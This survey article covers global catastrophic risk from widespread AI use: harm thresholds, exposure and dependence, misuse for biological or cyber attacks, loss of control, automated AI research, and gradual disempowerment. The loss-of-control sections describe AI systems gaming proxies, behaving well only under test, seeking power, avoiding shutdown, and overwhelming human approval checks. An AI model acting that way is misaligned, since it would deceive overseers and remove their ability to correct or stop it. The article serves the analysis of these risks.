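# Global catastrophic risks from the heavy use of AI and how they are assessed

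## What counts as a global catastrophe, and how heavily AI is used

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Researchers have listed artificial intelligence (AI) among these risks since at least 2008, and legislators have since begun to recognise the risk in law. AI here means machine systems that infer from their inputs how to produce text, predictions, decisions or actions. Much of the discussion concerns what one very capable system might do, or what one person might do with it. Heavy use, in which people and institutions hand so many decisions to AI that society comes to depend on it, adds other risks. A fault that would once have stayed local can spread widely, and small harms can recur often enough to add up.

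Estimating how likely a global catastrophe from heavy use of AI is requires deciding how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The thresholds that researchers and legislators use differ by a factor of millions.

### Global, existential and systemic risk

The most common academic definition comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. The book sorts risks by scope (how many people a disaster would affect) and intensity (how badly it would affect them), with probability as a third variable. A fatal car crash has the highest intensity for its victim but only personal scope, while a rise of 0.001 °C in the world's temperature is global in scope but too small to notice. A risk is globally catastrophic when it is high in both scope and intensity, meaning that it would cause at least significant harm to a large part of humanity,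 or to future generations as well.

Existential risk is the extreme corner of that diagram. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, had earlier defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On this definition, a world war with conventional weapons is not existential, because humanity could eventually recover, but a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be, even if it killed few people. The US Congress chose a narrower meaning in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*). The Act's definition covers only human extinction, so it excludes the permanent dictatorship.

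Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether an event should count because of how history turns out after it or because of how it changes humanity's prospects at the time. A collapse from which people recover by luck might count on the second reading but not on the first.

Systemic risk is defined by how harm spreads rather than by its size. It is the risk that harm spreads through the links between parts of a society or market, so that the whole suffers more than the first part to fail. In a bank run, for example, one bank fails, the banks that lent to it fail next, and firms with no connection to the first bank find that they cannot borrow. (EU law on AI uses the phrase differently, tying it to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models.) A systemic failure may affect only one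 town's payment terminals, but it may also turn a local fault into a global catastrophe. Congress allowed for this when it included threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" in its definition of catastrophic threats.

### Where different authors set the bar

Bostrom and Cirkovic count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, as an influenza pandemic might, but not if it causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, as a major earthquake might. They deliberately left the definition vague between those points. Their partial list of past disasters that meet the higher threshold includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. They added that the length of such a list depends on how one divides "misfortunes and chronic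 conditions" into separate cases. This matters for AI because some of the harms that people fear from it would look more like a chronic condition than an event. Congress gave no numerical threshold.

Forecasters need a numerical definition of catastrophe to score their predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and generalist forecasters with proven records debated long-run threats for four months. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the paper's lead author explained that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, or about 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. According to one commentary,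 *the extinction tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a far lower threshold. It reports a Delphi study, an expert survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The study asked 272 experts to rate harms from AI on a five-point scale. The top level, "catastrophic", began at more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

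The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets the lowest threshold for a catastrophe. It regulates the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

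| Source | Human toll | Money | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, as Karger explained it to 80,000 Hours | 10% of humanity, about 800 million deaths | none | within five years |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths clearly enough, 10,000 clearly too few | $10 trillion clearly enough, $10 billion clearly too little | damage on a global scale |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
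| California Legislature | more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage | a single incident of a listed kind |
| U.S. Code | no figure | no figure | significant harm or setback to civilisation at the global scale |

The highest figure for human casualties is 16 million times the lowest. The figures for financial loss deserve at least as much suspicion. The threshold for the Delphi study's top category is about $100 billion, which is ten times the loss Bostrom and Cirkovic gave for a major earthquake that does not qualify as a global catastrophe, and a hundredth of the loss they gave for a pandemic that does. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so the world produces more than $100 billion every nine hours. Hurricane Katrina did roughly that much damage in 2005, and few people would call it a global catastrophe. An AI failure that cost as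 much would roughly meet the study's threshold even if it killed no one.

The financial and human thresholds are only loosely matched. Dividing the first by the second gives $1 million per death for Bostrom and Cirkovic, $100,000 per death for the Delphi study, and $20 million per person killed or seriously injured for California. An expert in the Delphi study thinking of financial losses was therefore using a much lower threshold than one thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at the same level may not be equivalent, that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

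California's low figure makes more sense given its purpose, which is to trigger duties for developers. A law that required incident reports only after a million deaths would be useless. But researchers have also adopted the figure. In October 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, a co-author of a paper on AI-enabled terrorism from Harvard's Belfer Center, told the Harvard Gazette that the group had borrowed its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from laws on frontier AI. The interview was headlined *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, and its introduction quotes a company prospectus on an "existential threat to humanity", so a reader could easily confuse an event that meets the paper's threshold with one that threatens human existence.

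The conditions in the last column also make sudden catastrophes more likely to qualify than gradual ones. SB 53 requires a single incident, and the tournament required the deaths to fall within five years, so an enormous harm that built up over thirty years could fail both tests.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster analysts commonly split a risk into three parts. The hazard is the event or process that can do damage, exposure is the number of people and things within its reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them if it reached them. (Saeri and colleagues instead count exposure as part of vulnerability and call the rest "sensitivity".) Bostrom and Cirkovic make the same point about earthquakes without using the three labels. People can't control plate tectonics, which creates the hazard, but they do decide whether to build cities near fault lines, which affects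 exposure, and whether to make the buildings able to withstand shaking, which affects vulnerability. If everyone lived in tents, the same earthquakes would do little damage.

The split shows why heavy use of AI can raise risk even if the models never change. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one conversation out of a million, and that each user has one conversation a week. This happens about once a week with a million users and about a thousand times a week with a billion. The increase comes entirely from exposure, which grows with the number of conversations.

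Vulnerability is harder to notice as it grows. A clinic might use the same model to sort incoming patients by urgency. In the first year, the nurses still do the sorting and glance at the model's list. Five years later, the clinic has cut their hours, and the newer staff have never sorted patients without the list. An outage or a bad update that would have been a nuisance in the first year now leaves sick people waiting. What people use AI for also matters, as well as how much they use it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a scientific body that the General Assembly set up in 2025, compares two uses of general-purpose AI in health care. Clinics use it to draft administrative documents, where a mistake does little harm. People also ask it about their symptoms, where a mistake can do serious harm (reportedly one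 chatbot conversation in four concerns health or wellness). Users often assume that a fluent, confident answer is reliable, which makes them less likely to catch a mistake.

Heavy use of AI increases exposure to its faults more or less by definition, but it doesn't have to increase vulnerability. A clinic that rehearses for outages and keeps a second supplier may use AI all day and be little more vulnerable than before. Vulnerability increases when people let the alternatives to AI lapse, as tends to happen with skills and equipment that nobody uses. AI can also make people less vulnerable to other hazards, as when radiologists use it to find breast cancer earlier.

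Some of the three parts are also easier to measure than others. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that craters and telescope surveys constrain estimates of the asteroid hazard. They saw no rigorous way to assign a probability to a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, and thought analysts would have to rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and judgement. Catastrophe from AI is closer to the second case, but exposure can be measured at least partly by counting users.

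### How much AI people use, and how far they depend on it

The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Conversational AI reached a billion users less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to that many. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Adoption in the global South is far behind that in the global North.

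These figures measure how many people and firms use AI, but not how much they depend on it. Most of the 100 million users in the first two months were trying something out. A billion weekly users is better evidence of habit, but a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday would manage without it. Similarly, a company that reports using AI in a survey may have a pilot project in its marketing department or a payroll that nobody can run by hand any more, and a single adoption percentage counts the two alike. To find out whether an institution depends on AI, one would have to ask whether staff could still do the work if the tool stopped, how soon another supplier could step in, and whether anyone would notice if the output were bad.

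There are some signs of dependence on AI, mostly indirect. More than 3 million researchers use protein structures predicted by a single AI system, AlphaFold, though a laboratory that doubts a structure can in principle test it. A stronger sign is the panel's observation that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and rely on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt" to local conditions.

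AI agents could deepen the reliance. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and act towards a goal, with little or no human direction at each step. A person usually reads a chatbot's output before a mistake in it can do harm, but an agent may act on a mistake before anyone sees it. The panel says the shift towards agents is under way and expects their adoption to depend on how well they become able to do knowledge work with little or no oversight. One study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. This measures ability and does not show how many organisations use agents for real work. The panel's examples of use come largely from research: automated chemistry laboratories that find new materials more than ten times as fast, and screening of scientific literature that cut the workload by roughly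 60% in some settings. Both are gains in speed, and a team that lost the tool could in most cases still do the work, but more slowly.

The supply of AI is far more concentrated than its use. By the estimates the panel gives, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and a small number of countries control critical inputs for AI chips. As a result, a small number of models handle requests from a billion people and from any business that has built its product on one of them.

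However, open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, spread control over AI more widely. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they trail the best closed models by about six months, so the capabilities a leading company develops are soon available to others. Open-weight models do less to increase variety, because thousands of altered copies of one model may well share its faults.

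### Four views of the danger

People who accept all these figures still draw very different conclusions. Some expect a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt and identifiable event such as an engineered pandemic or the escape of AI systems from human control. Others expect an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms to work, knowledge, politics and the environment weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. A third group worries most about monoculture, the reliance of many institutions on the same few models, because a single flaw could make them all fail at once. Sceptics think that warnings of catastrophe overstate what AI can do, understate how well institutions adapt, or draw attention away from existing harms. Much of the disagreement is about matters of fact, namely whether AI really makes it easier for an attacker to kill on a large scale, whether agents stay within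 the limits people set, whether the failures of different AI systems coincide and spread, and whether slow harms accumulate faster than societies repair them.

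## The case that catastrophe would come as a sudden event

People who expect a decisive catastrophe usually have one of two events in mind. Someone might use AI to carry out an attack they could not have managed without it, or capable AI systems might act outside anyone's control in a way that people could not reverse, or could reverse only with great effort or loss.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) traces catastrophic risk to four sources. Three of them, malicious use, organisational failure and rogue AI, could each cause a sudden disaster. Malicious use is deliberate harm, such as terrorism with an engineered virus. Organisational failure covers accidents comparable to Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, including the leak or theft of a dangerous model. Rogue AI is the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than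 their makers. The fourth source, an AI race, is competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. It makes the other three more likely, and it could also let an automated war escalate before anyone had time to intervene. But some of what the paper lists under the AI race, such as mass unemployment and dependence on AI, would happen gradually.

People who hold this view now often add that AI systems may take over AI research, which would leave less time to react. One researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed in 2025, called this "kind of like a superset worry", since systems that improved themselves would get better at everything, including the dangerous things. Debate over such scenarios intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday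 Scenarios* (2026).

### How an attack would unfold

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each danger as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For the hazard to lead to the consequence, an attacker needs intent, capability, access to tools and materials, and a way past the safeguards.

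Some people do want to cause mass death. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world, released poison in the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues count 13 people killed and 5,800 seriously injured. That toll is more than a hundred times California's threshold but far below those in the Delphi study and the forecasting tournament. The cult wanted to kill many more people than it did, and the fear is that AI would help a similar group succeed. Heavy use of AI probably does little to make more people want mass death, but if a billion people use chatbots, most of the few who do want it will have access to one.

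The argument depends mostly on capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They say that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months, which would make it some 250 times cheaper after a decade. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to create one, so if AI assistants raised that number a hundredfold, the risk would also rise a hundredfold.

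The proportionality assumes that the newly capable people would be as likely to want a pandemic as the trained scientists are, but they could be more or less likely. It also assumes that AI can supply most of what an amateur lacks. Chin found that researchers disagree about how much language models alone would help an attacker, and thought the risk was clearer when an attacker combines them with specialised biological design tools. He knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. A model's good answers to biology questions are also weak evidence that it can help someone succeed in the laboratory, and the measured results of such help are still disputed.

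Access to dangerous tools depends on the least careful supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that publishes a biological model because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If that team is wrong, other teams' caution doesn't help. Heavy use brings more developers into the market. As an illustration, if each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. Desktop DNA synthesisers raise a similar problem because their owners may be able to avoid the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders.

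Chin lists safeguards meant to stop an attacker from getting help, including identity checks on customers, detection of malicious users and better security around models. He adds measures to limit a pandemic once it has begun. The early safeguards become harder to run as the number of users grows, because an attacker's questions look much like a biology student's. A company with a hundred times as many students among its customers must either let more suspicious questions through or refuse many more honest ones.

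The last step, mass harm, depends mainly on whether the weapon spreads by itself. In the anthrax attacks of 2001, someone with expert knowledge and sophisticated laboratory equipment infected 22 people, five of whom died. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. The contagious omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Biological attack is the standard example of a sudden catastrophe because a contagious disease would keep spreading after a single successful attack.

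A cyberattack is a less direct way to cause mass death, because the harm depends on what the attacker hits. Stuxnet, a computer worm built without modern AI, reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and killed no one. But heavy use of AI matters more here than in biology, because the connected systems are themselves the target. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, an older survey of scenarios, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that a virus with some AI could become a global risk if the machines it infected were spread across the world or could act across it. They expected later attacks to do more damage, because there would be more robots and other machines capable of causing injury.

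### How people might lose control

The other route involves no attacker and starts when a developer trains a system to pursue a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. The system may learn to pursue the stand-in to an extreme, which Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. Its goals might also drift as it adapts to new surroundings.

Chin traces the fear of a sudden AI catastrophe to two older ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so making it more intelligent would not by itself give it good goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help achieve many different goals. Together they suggest that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would seek power whatever its final goal, even if it hated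 no one and was not conscious.

In their failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki accept this only as a conditional claim. They cite a mathematical result that the best strategies in some models of decision-making tend to keep options open or gather power, but they note that it does not establish that trained systems will follow such strategies. Heavy use would still give bad goals more chances to affect what happens. Each new use may involve a situation the developer has not tested, and a million agents running on one model would share many of the faults it acquired in training.

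To do much damage, the system must also be able to act. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators may simply grant it broad access because this makes a product more useful, whereas popular accounts imagine that it escapes. A firm might first let an agent read its customer records, then let it correct them, and later let it issue refunds. Each permission saves somebody time. If enough firms made enough of these decisions, agents would have access to systems across much of the economy without having broken into any of them.

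People would then have to fail to notice what the system was doing. Tests cover a limited range of conditions, and a deceptive system might behave well whenever it was being tested. Requiring human approval is a weaker check than it sounds, because someone who must approve several hundred actions an hour has no time to understand them. Heavy use also increases the number of actions faster than the number of people who can review them. How far current agents overstep their limits is an empirical question, but the argument depends only on nobody noticing a serious case in time.

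Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a dangerous system often works, provided that people notice the danger in time, know which machines to stop, and can stop them without causing something worse. Heavy use can undermine all three conditions. The system's activity may be spread across several companies and countries, other people and programs may already have acted on its outputs, and a hospital or payment network may be unable to work without it. The owner could then still switch it off but would have strong reasons not to. Fallback systems and staff who can still do the work by hand reduce this problem, though both cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

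Chin compares such a catastrophe to the Chilean coup of September 1973. The governing coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, but it could do little when the armed forces turned against it, and 17 years of military dictatorship followed. The coup is a good comparison for speed and surprise but a weaker one for means, because the Chilean military already had the weapons and the chain of command. An AI system would have to acquire something equivalent, or people would have to give it to the system in the ordinary course of business.

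### Automated AI research

Both routes would leave less time for a response if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in the 1960s, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the automation of AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people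 could understand or control it.

This is weaker support for a sudden catastrophe than it first appears, because people can think automated research is dangerous without expecting explosive growth. In sixteen of the interviews, people also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have both named the risk and expressed such doubts. One company researcher expected the change to be gradual and thought it had already begun.

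Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and choosing what to research, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. A company researcher was tracking the length of tasks that AI could complete, and thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. He assumed one doubling every four months, which would mean AI reaching that length in about spring 2027.

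Field and colleagues attribute much of the split to culture. Company researchers said that they discussed self-improving AI regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. Some academics said that scepticism was part of their training, and one said that a person who raised the subject could get "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each side also gave reasons to doubt the other's judgement. People in the companies had watched several confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, while sceptics said that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. These reasons don't establish whether the obstacles are real, and some of the researchers may have changed their minds after another year of progress.

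The sample also makes 20 out of 25 a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe, though the reasons people gave are still informative. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not. Seven came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten from personal networks and referrals. An AI model also helped to classify the answers.

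Many of those interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The paper's abstract gives the number as 17 of 25, but its results section gives it as half of the 20 people who addressed the question clearly. The most common reasons were that release would help competitors and that companies would rather use scarce computing power for their own research. Others said companies need revenue too badly to hold back a product. If companies did keep the systems internal, the heavy use that mattered most would happen out of public view, with a handful of companies running very many copies of a model and few outsiders able to check on them.

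### What would make the harm permanent

A sudden disaster can be enormous and still leave humanity able to recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would meet the forecasting tournament's definition of a catastrophe but leave about seven billion people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask what more would have to happen for the loss to be permanent. They consider three such outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future.

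They describe six barriers that might fail in a loss of control. The developer fails to give the system the right goals, testers miss or misjudge the problem, and limits on access don't hold. Companies and governments then allow the deployment anyway, nobody intervenes effectively once the harm begins, and the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need. Any one of these barriers could stop the sequence if it were strong enough, but other routes to catastrophe skip some of them. For instance, a terrorist's model may do exactly what the terrorist asks, so there is no failure of goals to prevent.

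If six barriers each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail together one time in a million. But heavy use of AI makes independence the least plausible of these assumptions. A company might use one AI model to write code, test it and watch for intrusions, so a fault in the model could weaken three protections at once. Commercial pressure could also weaken several at once by leading to hurried testing, broad permissions and weak regulation. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which appear separate may rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or sources of information.

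They express the final step as a sum. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let Q be the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if C happens. The total probability of a permanent outcome is then

P(permanent outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without C).

Suppose that C has a probability of 10% and Q is 90%. Sudden catastrophes then contribute one percentage point of existential risk. Now suppose that better safeguards halve the probability of C to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered, and that existential risk from sudden catastrophes falls only to 0.8 points. Q has dropped to 84%, even though both risks are lower. An estimate of humanity's chance of recovery is therefore hard to interpret without the probability of the catastrophe. The last term of the sum covers permanent losses without a sudden catastrophe, including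 a slow surrender of human influence. The case for a sudden event leaves these losses out.

These figures are only illustrations. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probabilities of their own and say that they have no empirically validated chain of events leading to a permanent outcome. The last step in the chain has the least support. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an argument for extinction has to explain why those who survived the initial disaster would die too. Evidence that AI could help start a pandemic or disable a power grid is not enough to show this.

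### Objections

A deliberate attack would not require a superintelligence, which nobody has built, because the human supplies the purpose and much of the work, and the AI has to be good only at the parts the human cannot do. Turchin and Denkenberger described possible catastrophes at every level of AI, starting with specialised programs that find weaknesses in software or write convincing fraudulent emails. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system of moderate ability can become dangerous if it is widely deployed or given an important role.

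Without superintelligence, the case for a sudden catastrophe through loss of control is much less convincing. Chin's sudden version starts from superintelligence, and the two theses behind it concern what such a system would do. A less capable system might still cause a serious accident, perhaps a very large one, but people would have a better chance of stopping it. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that they have not shown that present or moderately capable systems could produce an existential outcome. The case for a sudden global catastrophe without superintelligence therefore rests mainly on misuse and large accidents, and the case for sudden extinction is considerably weaker.

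Critics also object that the causal steps are vague. Chin, who takes the danger seriously, largely agrees about loss of control. He writes that people who argue for this risk typically leave out the physical steps and present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. His own flowchart, in which an AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, comes from a work of fiction. The biological and cyber routes are clearer, since real attacks have followed much of the same path without AI.

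Defenders of the loss-of-control argument can reply that the details matter little if people prevent the catastrophe earlier, either by not building such a system or by making sure of its goals first. That is a reasonable position for someone deciding whether to train a more capable model, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely the catastrophe is. Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring smaller things instead, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. Such measurements could show whether particular safeguards work on current systems. Applying them to a superintelligence would still require assuming that a far more capable system would fail, and reveal itself, in similar ways.

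## The case that harm would build up slowly

Some researchers think that looking for one catastrophic event misses part of the danger. AI could do lasting damage through many changes that people find tolerable one at a time, and there might never be an identifiable moment of catastrophe. This view has two main versions. In one, harms from AI weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. In the other, institutions keep running but stop needing people, and so gradually stop serving them.

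### How moderate harms could end in collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) introduced the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. On the accumulative path, small disruptions reduce a society's resilience, its ability to take a shock and recover, until it collapses irreversibly. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total does.

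In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each disrupt one part of society, such as a labour market or the supply of news. These disruptions spread along particular links between the parts and make one another worse. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence would disrupt almost every system at once.

A toy calculation shows why the final shock could be ordinary. Suppose that a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, that harms from AI remove 5 units of this capacity every year, and that courts, schools, regulators and the press restore 4. The society could survive a shock of 70 units at any time in the next 30 years, but the same shock would be fatal after that. If repair ran at 5 units a year, it would never become fatal. The argument therefore depends on repair falling behind damage for a long time, which Kasirzadeh says might happen because the damage can reach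 the institutions that do the repairing.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The trigger doesn't suit the argument very well, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A financial crisis like that of 2008, which societies survived, would have made the point better.

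Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies around the world. But societies also recovered from the pandemic, so it is evidence for both sides. She also considers whether anyone could track so many interacting harms, and proposes a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. She leaves open which warning signs they should look for.

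If the accumulative view is right, present harms such as surveillance and misinformation could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. The common division between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about existential risk would then make less sense. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, drew this division in 2023 when he said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's present harms, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious".

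### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy. It gives more weight to the fact that these systems have needed people in order to function. A government that starves its workers, for example, soon loses its tax revenue and its army. If AI can do what workers, soldiers and officials do, the pressure to look after people weakens, even if no AI system seeks power and each one does roughly what its owner asks.

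This argument depends on heavy use of AI. If one company replaces its staff with AI, workers elsewhere can still strike and pay taxes. Workers lose this leverage only when most employers and public bodies have made the same change.

Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which might slowly steer society away from what they want. A police force, for instance, can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. He also described a danger in which training produces systems that seek influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. "Slow" is relative here, since Christiano added in the comments that the period in which people lost control might look brief to an onlooker. His median expectation was that people would avoid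 catastrophe.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. The best known is the production web, in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually they form a closed loop, producing for one another, and neither their staff nor their customers give them a reason to protect human well-being.

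### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI took over most work, people would lose their influence as workers and, without wages, much of their influence as customers. Competition would push firms to automate, because a company that waited for human approval would be slower than one that didn't. Expectations would add to the pressure, because a student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts has little reason to learn how, and the resulting shortage of translators gives firms another reason to buy the AI. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might get no early warning from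 their pay.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on investments or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

A less familiar argument is that AI could remove a rough limit on the damage done by harmful culture. Beliefs and customs compete for followers, and harmful ones often do well, but an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's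 Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users brought out similar behaviour in other companies' systems with a few lines of text. The example is weak because people did most of the spreading, but it shows a pattern passing from one model to the next through public writing.

States have needed citizens for money, force and administration. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently. Automating policing and administration would remove these checks and make protest easier to predict and prevent. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they might also become too complicated for citizens to challenge without its help.

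The state may restrain companies, and public opinion may restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can just as easily run in a harmful direction. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both law and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly lobby for friendlier laws and run advertising that makes replacement seem natural. Those laws would then bring them more profit to spend on influence. Fixing a problem in one system can also put more strain on another. If the state makes up for lost wages with payments, people's living standards come to depend on the state continuing to act in their interest.

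### A state that stops living on wages

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a change in tax revenue could weaken a government's ties to its citizens. They give no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. A democracy raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on profits.

1. Firms replace most of their workers with AI, and too few new jobs appear. This is an assumption, since earlier waves of automation moved people into other work.
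2. The state manages to tax the profits from AI, so it still raises 100 units, but now 80 come from profits and 20 from wages. This is also an assumption, because companies might move their profits abroad.
3. Spending on people no longer pays for itself. A training scheme that costs 5 units and raises wages by 10% used to bring in 8 units of revenue and now brings in 2. This follows by arithmetic from the earlier steps.
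4. The government cuts such schemes and pays less attention to what citizens want. This is the central assumption.
5. Most households now live on state payments. The government can threaten to stop the payments, while citizens have little work or tax to withhold. The dependence follows from the first two steps if most people own little capital, but it is an assumption that a government would exploit it.
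6. Citizens try to reverse the change and fail. This assumes that elections no longer constrain the government and that its automated police obey it.

The evidence for the fourth step comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that these governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and need the public's consent less. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. A democracy that grew rich on AI would start out more like Norway than like an oil monarchy. Neither comparison is close, though, because even an oil-rich government needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and the argument is about governments that no longer need them.

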